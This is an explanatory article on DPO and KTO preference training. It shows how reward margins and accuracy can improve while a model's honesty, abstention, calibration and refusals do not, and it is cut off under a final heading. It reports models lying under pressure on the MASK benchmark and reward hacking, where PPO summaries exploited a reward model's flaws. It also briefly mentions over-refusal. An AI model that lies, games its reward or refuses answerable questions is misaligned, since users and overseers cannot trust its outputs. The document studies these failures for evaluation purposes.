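# When preference training looks successful and behaviour does not improve: DPO and KTO reward margins against held-out tests of honesty, abstention and calibration

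## What the training metrics measure and what behavioural evaluations measure

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Preference training comes after this and adjusts the model using answers that people or other models have judged better or worse. Two common methods are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), from 2024. Both are simpler than reinforcement learning, largely because the model only has to assign probabilities to existing answers during training, rather than generate new ones.

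During training, the software reports the margin between the model's scores for good and bad answers. DPO and KTO both train the model to widen this margin. A rising margin sometimes means that the model is giving better answers, but the margin can also rise while the model's own answers stay the same or become less honest, less willing to admit ignorance, or more overconfident. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the manual page for KTO in the open-source training library TRL, nevertheless describes a rising margin as a sign that "the model is improving and generating better responses over time".

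### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

Each example in a DPO preference dataset contains a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ that raters preferred, and a rejected response $y_l$. Before training starts, the software freezes a copy of the model, usually the version produced by supervised fine-tuning. This copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the model that training updates is $\pi_\theta$. The notation $\pi(y \mid x)$ stands for the probability that a model assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$.

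DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There, developers fit a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ to the preferences and then train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has drifted from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that drift. Developers add the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

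Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to aim at the same optimum with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. They start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

The best model scales the reference probability of every response exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging turns this into an expression for the reward:

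$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, so it is far too expensive to estimate. It turns out not to matter. The usual statistical model of such choices, the Bradley-Terry model, puts the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference of the two rewards enters, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Fitting the trainable model to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss, averaged over the dataset:

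$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward: beta times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the response more likely, negative if training has made it less likely, and zero if the probability has not changed.

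The implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the reward margin.

The cancellation that saves computation in DPO also means that the loss does not change if both implicit rewards drop by the same amount. If the dataset had preferences over every possible response, the rewards could not all drop together, because probabilities must add up to one. But a real dataset has two responses per prompt, and the loss does not directly constrain the probabilities of other responses.

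Hugging Face's manual page *DPO Trainer* notes that the margin typically widens because training makes the rejected responses less likely, rather than because it makes the chosen ones more likely. Rafailov and colleagues describe each training step as raising the likelihood of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly. But both changes act on the same parameters, and the net effect can be to make the chosen response less likely.

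### KTO and its unpaired labels

KTO does without pairs. Each example is a prompt, one response and a label, desirable or undesirable, which makes data much easier to collect: a thumbs-up button is enough. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the shape of the loss from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. With $r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the loss is

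$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_\theta$ does not include the factor beta, which appears in the value function instead. The weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for desirable examples and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones, and the two weights compensate for an imbalance between them in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a $\lambda_D$ of 10 to 15 and a $\lambda_U$ of 1 when there is one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones.

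The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. A desirable response therefore gets a high value only if its log-ratio exceeds this divergence. Measuring the divergence properly would require sampling responses from the model, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and set any negative result to zero. They call the estimate biased but convenient. The "KL" curve on a KTO dashboard is this estimate, so it too is computed from responses in the dataset rather than from text the model generated.

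With KTO, too, the gap between the implied rewards of desirable and undesirable examples can grow while both rewards fall. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that both decline when the learning rate is too high, whereas ideally only the rewards of undesirable examples should.

### What the software logs

Hugging Face's trainers print the following, during training and again on any evaluation set that the user supplies.

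| Logged quantity | What it is |
|---|---|
| Chosen reward | Mean implicit reward of the chosen (in KTO, desirable) responses |
| Rejected reward | Mean implicit reward of the rejected (in KTO, undesirable) responses |
| Reward margin | Chosen reward minus rejected reward |
| Reward accuracy | Share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward; the KTO page lists no such metric |
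| Loss | Mean DPO or KTO loss |

Other libraries log much the same metrics, but the scales can differ. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* shows a sample log with a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. That margin is about a tenth of the difference between the two rewards, so the library probably applies a scaling factor a second time when it computes the margin. Margins from different codebases are not safe to compare without checking how each one is scaled.

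All of these quantities come from teacher forcing. The software feeds the model a finished response and reads off, position by position, the probability of the token that comes next in the dataset; a token is a word or a piece of one. The log-probability of the whole response is the sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Training computes the reward margin on the dataset's responses, so the model predicts each token from the dataset's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. In free generation it predicts from its own earlier tokens, and one unlikely word near the start can lead it into text that no preference pair covers. The margin doesn't directly measure how the model behaves there. The dataset's responses can differ widely from the model's own even before training starts, because developers often reuse public preference datasets whose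 responses came from other models.

### A worked example

In an example with one preference pair and a beta of 0.1, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42. Training lowers these to −45 and −72. The chosen reward is then 0.1 × (−45 + 40) = −0.5 and the rejected reward is 0.1 × (−72 + 42) = −3.0. The margin has risen from 0 to 2.5, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.079, and reward accuracy is 1. But the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than before ($e^5 \approx 148$). Researchers call this pattern likelihood displacement.

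Quite different changes would give the same readings:

| What happened | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses fell | −40 → −45 | −42 → −72 | −0.5 | −3.0 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| Only the rejected one fell | −40 → −40 | −42 → −67 | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| Only the chosen one rose | −40 → −15 | −42 → −42 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.079 |

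Margin, loss and accuracy alone cannot distinguish these rows, so it is worth also plotting the chosen reward, which can. But all of these metrics cover only the two responses in the pair. At log-probabilities of −40 and −42, those responses together had about five chances in a quintillion of appearing when the model wrote freely. Nearly all of the probability was on other responses, both before and after training, and the parameter changes that moved these two responses moved all the others too.

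Reward accuracy can count a pair as correct even when the rejected response is still the more likely one, because each reward measures how much a response's log-probability has changed relative to the reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for an explanation of quantum entanglement for a ten-year-old. The log-probability of the chosen answer, which is about magic coins, rises from −16.1 to −15.3, while that of the rejected answer, which uses textbook language, falls from −12.5 to −12.8. With a beta of 0.1, the rewards are 0.08 and −0.03, so the pair counts as correct even though the textbook answer is still about twelve times as likely as the one about coins ($e^{2.5} \approx 12$).

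Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. They consider this ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because a deployed system samples from the model and not from the ratio of two models. The preference-trained models they examined ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. Zephyr 7B DPO, an open model, reached 42% on one validation set, where perfect optimisation of its objective would have given about 99% at a middling beta. Length explains part of the shortfall, since longer responses have lower probabilities and the chosen ones tend to be longer. Correcting for length raises Zephyr's ranking accuracy to 54%. Ranking accuracy is also computed by teacher forcing, and Chen and colleagues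 explicitly do not recommend it as a measure of quality.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) directly compared how well models score recorded responses with how well they write their own. The researchers trained models of 770 million parameters with IPO, a close relative of DPO that uses the same implicit reward. The offline models learned from a fixed set of response pairs, while the online models learned from responses they had just written. A much larger preference model, used in place of human raters, compared each model's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The offline models ranked the recorded pairs correctly 60 to 70% of the time, and the online models slightly less than half the time, which is no better than guessing. Yet the online models generally wrote better answers. Among the offline runs alone, accuracy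 on the pairs had little correlation with win rate against the opponent.

In the same experiments, the probability of the winning responses fell in every run, and fell most in the offline ones. Offline training still produced better answers than the starting model, so a falling chosen reward does not prove failure either. The models were small and the raters were simulated, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger systems, but the experiments show that answer quality cannot be inferred from reward accuracy alone.

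### Honesty, abstention and calibration

A behavioural evaluation scores what the model writes in free generation. Win rate is a general measure. Honesty, abstention and calibration are narrower, and each must be defined in terms of something that can be counted.

Honesty is the easiest of the three to confuse with something else, usually accuracy. Many honesty benchmarks check whether answers are true, so a model can improve on them simply by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing a model's statement with its own belief. It defines lying as making a statement $S$ that differs from the belief $B$, with the intent of causing a receiver to believe $S$. Accuracy instead compares $B$ with the ground truth $T$. The model's "belief" is the answer it consistently gives when nothing pushes it to deceive.

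Each MASK example uses one checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A pressure prompt gives the model a situation where a false figure would be useful. Three neutral prompts, plus two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions, establish what the model believes. A second language model extracts the value stated in each response, and a program compares the values. A model that answers 9% to the neutral prompts and under pressure is honest but wrong, while one that answers 11.4% to the neutral prompts and 5% under pressure is accurate but lying.

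Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are poor evidence about current systems, but they show that accuracy and honesty scores can move in opposite directions. The benchmark counts explicit falsehoods but not misleading omissions. Its automated pipeline agreed with hand labelling on 86.4% of 150 sampled examples, so small differences between two checkpoints are hard to trust.

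In MASK, Ren and colleagues define a model's honesty score as one minus the share of examples on which it lies. They record evasion under pressure and the lack of a stable belief separately, and count neither as a lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least of the ten models in their table, on 26.6% of examples, for a score of 73.4%. No model in their comparison was openly honest more than 46% of the time, so much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score must come from examples on which it neither lied nor told the truth. Training that only taught a model to be vague instead of lying would raise its honesty score, so the share of honest answers should be reported with it.

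Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", when the answer is unknown or unknowable. Evaluations need to measure both how often the model abstains on questions it cannot answer and how often it abstains on questions it should have answered, which is over-refusal. Without the second measure, a model that declined every question would score perfectly.

Stated confidence cannot replace counts of answers and refusals. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gradually raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that models' stated confidence did not drop. This is correct in itself, because the chance of being right does not depend on the penalty for an error. But the decision whether to answer should depend on the penalty, and only those counts show whether it does.

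Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

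$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

The confidence used to measure calibration may be a number the model writes next to its answer, or one that researchers compute from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated samples. These measures can differ, so any report of calibration should specify which one was used.

A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence gives no hint of which answers are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model would have an ECE of zero if it always stated its own overall accuracy as its confidence. They report a similar result in training. When they rewarded Qwen3-8B, an open model, for calibrated confidence, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. AUROC is the probability that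 a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case with 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than a measure based on behavioural consensus because it clustered near 28%. But the consensus measure was twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it had a better Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome.

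ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on a standard knowledge test differed by up to about 13% between 10 bins and 20, because the model's stated confidence clustered at values such as 95 and 100.

The choice of which answers to include also affects expected calibration error (ECE). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* computes ECE only over questions that the model answered, and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) only over responses that contain a valid confidence score. Both choices are reasonable, but they make ECE depend on which questions the model declines. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, always at a confidence of 0.8, and gets 60 right. Its ECE is 0.2. If training then teaches it to decline 25 of the questions it got wrong, it gets 60 of 75 right, or 80%, and its ECE falls to zero even though its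 stated confidence has not changed. If it instead declines 25 that it got right, its ECE rises to 0.33.

### What "held-out" can mean

A developer who writes that a DPO run "generalised to held-out data" could be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

The weakest held-out test computes margin, accuracy and loss on preference pairs that the developer set aside from training. A good result means that the separation between chosen and rejected responses is more than memorisation of the training pairs. The test still uses teacher forcing, so a good result doesn't rule out any of the possibilities in the worked example, including that both responses became less likely.

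A stronger claim is about how the model answers unseen prompts in its own words, as scored by a person, a program or another model. This tests behaviour on the kind of question that the training covered. A test that scores freely written answers is still not held-out if its prompts come from the training set. The comparison of online and offline training described above, for example, scored freely written answers to training prompts, because the researchers did not set out to study generalisation to new prompts.

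The strongest claim is that a model improves on kinds of task it was not trained on. Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics problems and tested confidence on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics and general reasoning. MASK's pressure prompts allow a similar test of honesty. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists their six types: known facts, confidential facts supplied in the system prompt, doubling down on an earlier falsehood, fabricated statistics, continuations of a false draft, and disinformation on request. A developer who uses only preference pairs that penalise fabricated statistics could test the model on the other five types. If honesty improves only on statistics, the model has probably learned a rule about statistics.

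Any of these tests can lose its independence through repeated use. A developer who compares twenty checkpoints on the same unseen prompts and keeps the best one has fitted the choice to those prompts, even though no checkpoint was trained on them. Ren and colleagues guard against a similar problem by keeping 500 of MASK's 1,500 examples private, so they can detect whether models start to do better on the public examples than on the private ones.

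## Over-optimisation in DPO: answer quality falls while the objective still improves

Developers use the reward margin as a proxy for answer quality because they can't measure quality at every training step and the margin tends to rise as answers improve. But training optimises the margin, and can change the model until its responses no longer resemble the ones for which a higher margin meant better quality. Past that point, answers may get worse while the margin keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. Researchers first measured it carefully in RLHF, the year before DPO appeared.

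### The reward-model experiments of 2022

Tracking quality throughout training would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. They could check the gold score at any stage.

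They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

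Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gains eroded more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. In their runs, a stronger penalty acted like stopping training early, and it did not raise the gold score the model reached at a given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

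### Noise, missing coverage and exploited flaws

A proxy can fail in several ways, and only some of them make quality fall. The mildest is noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of a response with proxy score $\hat x$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

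If quality and noise vary equally, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Selecting on the proxy then brings half the apparent gain, but a higher score still means a better response on average. If this were the whole problem, a developer could safely pick the checkpoint with the highest score and expect less from it. Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was distributed differently or there was another cause.

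They mostly attribute over-optimisation to missing coverage in the training data. For example, if the training answers range from one sentence to three paragraphs, and longer answers are always better within that range, the proxy learns that longer is better. Optimisation then produces a ten-page answer, where the rule no longer holds. Gao and colleagues had seen models trained this way write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Length can also mislead within the range of the data. If good answers are longer only because they contain more information, padding an answer raises its score without adding information.

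Optimisation can also raise the reward by exploiting a specific error in the proxy. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached a higher reward than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. These summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. The 1B reward model was a poor proxy to begin with. It agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, while the 2.8B and 6.9B reward models agreed 73% and 77% of the time on the same pairs.

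Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a mechanism for this. Many reinforcement learning methods sample several responses to a prompt and make those with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward model overrates a bad response just enough to lift it above the average, the update makes that response more likely instead of less likely. Ono and colleagues gave less weight to updates whose direction would flip after a small change to the reward model, which improved win rates in most of their tests. This result supports their explanation but does not show that it accounts for most cases.

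The remedy depends on the cause of the loss. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of training a new reward model on fresh data in each of $k$ rounds. Under their simplifying assumptions, this would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, recovering some of the loss from missing coverage but none of the loss from noise.

### The same curve without a reward model

With no separate reward model to exploit, DPO might seem immune to over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this with DPO and two relatives. All three losses are functions of the reward margin $m$:

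| Method | Loss | Effect of a growing margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | The loss keeps falling, ever more slowly |
| SLiC | $\max(0, 1-m)$ | The loss falls until the margin reaches 1, then stays at zero |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | The loss falls until the margin reaches 1, then rises |

The researchers used Pythia, a family of open research models, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model for one pass through about 92,000 pairs of summaries from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts. They used seven values of beta for each method and size to cover a range of KL budgets, since a lower beta lets the model drift further from the reference model. To measure quality, they had each model summarise 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the one in the dataset, in random order.

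For all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Most low-beta runs peaked after a quarter of the epoch, or about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The 1B models began to deteriorate almost immediately. The 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation, which fits a loss that penalises overshooting. But SLiC's loss also stops rewarding a larger margin at 1, and SLiC behaved much like DPO. A win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the peak of any single run is uncertain, and the evidence for over-optimisation is that the same rise and fall recurs across dozens of runs.

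Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as their formula, so we cannot tell from these data which of the two is better.

The training metrics were almost useless for detecting the fall in quality. Among the DPO and SLiC runs, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the pairs better and wrote better summaries, and it disappeared within any one model size. The loss was no more useful. In ordinary language-model training, a lower loss usually goes with better performance, but a developer choosing between several DPO runs of the same model would have gained little by taking the one with the lowest loss.

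Rafailov and colleagues also looked at the chosen reward, which the previous section recommended plotting. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO begins, so those responses resemble samples from it. For true samples from the reference model, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

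which is never positive. In this common set-up the chosen reward should therefore fall as soon as the model moves at all. In the experiments the win rate first rose as the chosen reward fell, and later dropped as it fell further.

Models trained with DPO tend to write longer and longer answers, but this did not fully explain over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues repeated some runs with a correction for length, over-optimisation continued and may have become worse.

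### Why the loss allows it

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the preference data constrain the model. In their smallest example, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rates C. If the reference model gives all three the same probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model gives A and B equal probability. A model that gives A and B 50% each and C nothing therefore has the same loss, 0.693 per pair, as one that gives A and B 1% each and C 98%.

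The example depends on raters who contradict each other. In a second experiment, a small network chose paths through a tree, and the researchers trained it on a single preference between two paths, so there was nothing to contradict. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the data, though the DPO results were noisy between repetitions. In RLHF, a reward model's error on unfamiliar text does harm only if training leads the language model to produce that text. DPO computes its implicit reward from the language model, so an error on unfamiliar text is already a change in what the model writes.

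### What later experiments confirmed

The Pythia models were small even for 2024, and Rafailov and colleagues said they lacked the computing power to go further. But they found the same hump with the newer Gemma 2 2B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Other researchers have since reproduced the decline on larger models, though with different timing.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with DPO on the TL;DR data, fell well below a 50% win rate against its own starting point by the second epoch, so by then it was worse than with no preference training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports a later peak on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, where win rates rose for the first few epochs and then dropped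 for every base model tried. The checkpoint with the best evaluation loss was suboptimal, so computing the loss on held-out pairs did not solve the problem.

It is less clear how well the proposed remedies work. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that at a beta of 0.01, most earlier variants of DPO with extra regularisation still over-optimised. χPO was the exception, but it was less robust than the paper's own new loss in the Llama experiments. All three papers propose their own method and use DPO as the baseline, so DPO may do especially badly in their settings. The claim that DPO can over-optimise is now well supported, but how soon it does so seems to vary with the model, the data and beta.

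### Accuracy on fixed pairs

A more accurate reward might be a better guide to answer quality than the loss, but DPO's implicit reward seems to be less accurate than an explicit reward model. Huang and colleagues trained both on the TL;DR pairs, in the same order and with the same settings apart from beta, which only DPO has. Across three model sizes and four random seeds, they report a "regression" in DPO's validation accuracy relative to the explicit reward models. This does not show that DPO's accuracy declined during training.

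They suspect several causes. The explicit model's loss applies only at the final token, whereas DPO's applies to every token. DPO's loss also includes beta, which they set to 0.05. An explicit model can also change its reward a great deal by adjusting one final layer, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens for the same effect. They did not test these explanations separately.

The validation set was also unusually hard. Its pairs compare 241 combinations of the systems that wrote the summaries, compared with 47 in the training set. Even the explicit 1B reward model's accuracy ranged from 51% to 77% across batches of validation pairs. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which responses the pairs contain, and the responses a model writes late in training may resemble none of them.

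*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) examined that problem directly in creative writing. The study used online DPO, in which the current model writes two stories, a judge model picks one, and the DPO loss is applied to that pair. The judges ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. A separate 32B judge was the gold standard for both the smaller judges and the stories.

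The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size on fixed pairs of human-written stories. But the gold judge gave higher ratings to the writers trained with the verdict-only judges in seven of eight matched comparisons. Within the training of one 4B reasoning judge, agreement with the gold labels on fixed pairs rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, yet the writer trained with the earlier checkpoint was better.

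One reason may be that accuracy measures only how often a judge errs. Two judges with the same error rate can train a model towards different behaviour if they err on different kinds of story, and the mix of stories changes as the model learns. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation because they did not have the data to test it.

In one of their runs, a 4B model's rating from the proxy, the reasoning judge used to train it, rose from 1808 to 1971 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 502. These are Elo ratings, computed from pairwise comparisons. Each judge has its own scale, so only the directions of change can be compared.

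The gold judge may favour writers trained by verdict-only judges, because it also gives only verdicts and comes from the same model family as the other judges. A different judge preferred those writers' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, and no people rated the stories. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so the result does not show that reasoning caused the harm. The result is stronger evidence against choosing a judge by accuracy alone than for any particular kind of judge.

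### Where a proxy is informative

Training metrics can still be quite reliable over the range in which someone has checked them against the quality that matters. Huang and colleagues' larger PPO models, for example, improved as their reward rose, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to the human references nearly 80% of the time. Raychev and colleagues found that the lowest of five values of beta, 0.002, produced the highest gold ratings. In those runs of up to about 260 steps, it helped to let the model move further towards the judge's preferences.

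Over-optimisation can be predictable. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, or a KL divergence of about 6 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms). When they extended the experiment to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the gold scores well. But they needed gold scores to fit the curve, and they could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which are all that a developer sees without a separate evaluation.

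More preference data widens the useful range, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain in true quality:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$K$ is the KL divergence allowed in training, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality between responses, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ normally distributed values lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further from the reference model cannot raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful range of $K$ by only about 2.3 nats.

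The predicted growth of the divergence budget with dataset size closely matched experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. However, Aouad and colleagues tested explicit reward models, which DPO does not use, and $p$ is a stylised quantity that developers cannot simply look up. DPO developers can therefore use the formula to see how the budget should grow with the dataset, but not to decide at what divergence to stop training.

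In the DPO experiments, quality improved for between a quarter of an epoch and several epochs, so the range found for one model and dataset is a poor guide to another. The experiments measured quality only by a judge's general preference between summaries, stories or answers to instructions, and did not measure honesty, abstention or calibration. A reward margin that tracks summary quality for 23,000 pairs might stop tracking a model's tendency to abstain when it can't answer correctly much sooner, or might never track it.

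## A perfect reward margin with no change in refusals: Manacá-1B

In the over-optimisation experiments, DPO first improved what the models wrote and later made it worse. DPO can also fit its preference pairs almost perfectly without changing the model's answers. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, found this when they tried to make a small language model refuse harmful requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* describes their three attempts with DPO, none of which worked.

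Manacá-1B has 1.7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it from scratch for Brazilian Portuguese. Supervised fine-tuning then taught it to follow instructions, including harmful ones. The first generation of the fine-tuned model refused none of the held-out harmful requests in the developers' test. Refusal is a convenient behaviour for checking training metrics because, unlike honesty or calibration, a reader can usually recognise it at once.

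### The three attempts

Menezes and colleagues first trained the model on preference pairs from the harmful part of GigaVerbo, a Portuguese dataset, so none of the responses were the model's own. The model did not improve, and they describe it as over-optimised.

They then built pairs from the model's own behaviour. The rejected response was a harmful answer that the model had actually given, and the chosen one was a good refusal. Researchers call such data on-policy, and Chen and colleagues are among those who recommend it. The team trained twice on pairs of this kind, both times with a beta of 0.1:

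| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 3 |
| Training steps | 24 | 153 |
| Chosen reward | about 0 | +0.85 |
| Reward margin | about 0.006 | 1.03 |
| Reward accuracy | 0.56 | about 1.0 |
| Held-out harmful requests refused | no effect, no count given | 0 of 16 |

The short run barely trained the model. The long run separated nearly every pair correctly, but the model still refused none of the 16 held-out requests, though a test this small can't rule out a true refusal rate of up to about 19%. It also refused none of four prompts from its training data. Hugging Face's *Manacá-1B-Instruct*, the model card for the first generation, confirms that on-policy DPO left the model's answers unchanged even on training prompts.

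Menezes and colleagues tried DPO again on the second generation of the model, using about 28,400 public pairs of harmless and harmful responses and another public preference dataset. They report the same outcome but give no training metrics or refusal counts for this attempt, so most of the evidence comes from the long on-policy run.

They call its margin "perfect", which is a little misleading because reward accuracy had reached its maximum, but a margin has no upper limit. A margin of 1.03 corresponds to a loss of about 0.31, compared with 0.693 at the start and zero at best.

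### How a refusal can become 5,000 times likelier and never appear

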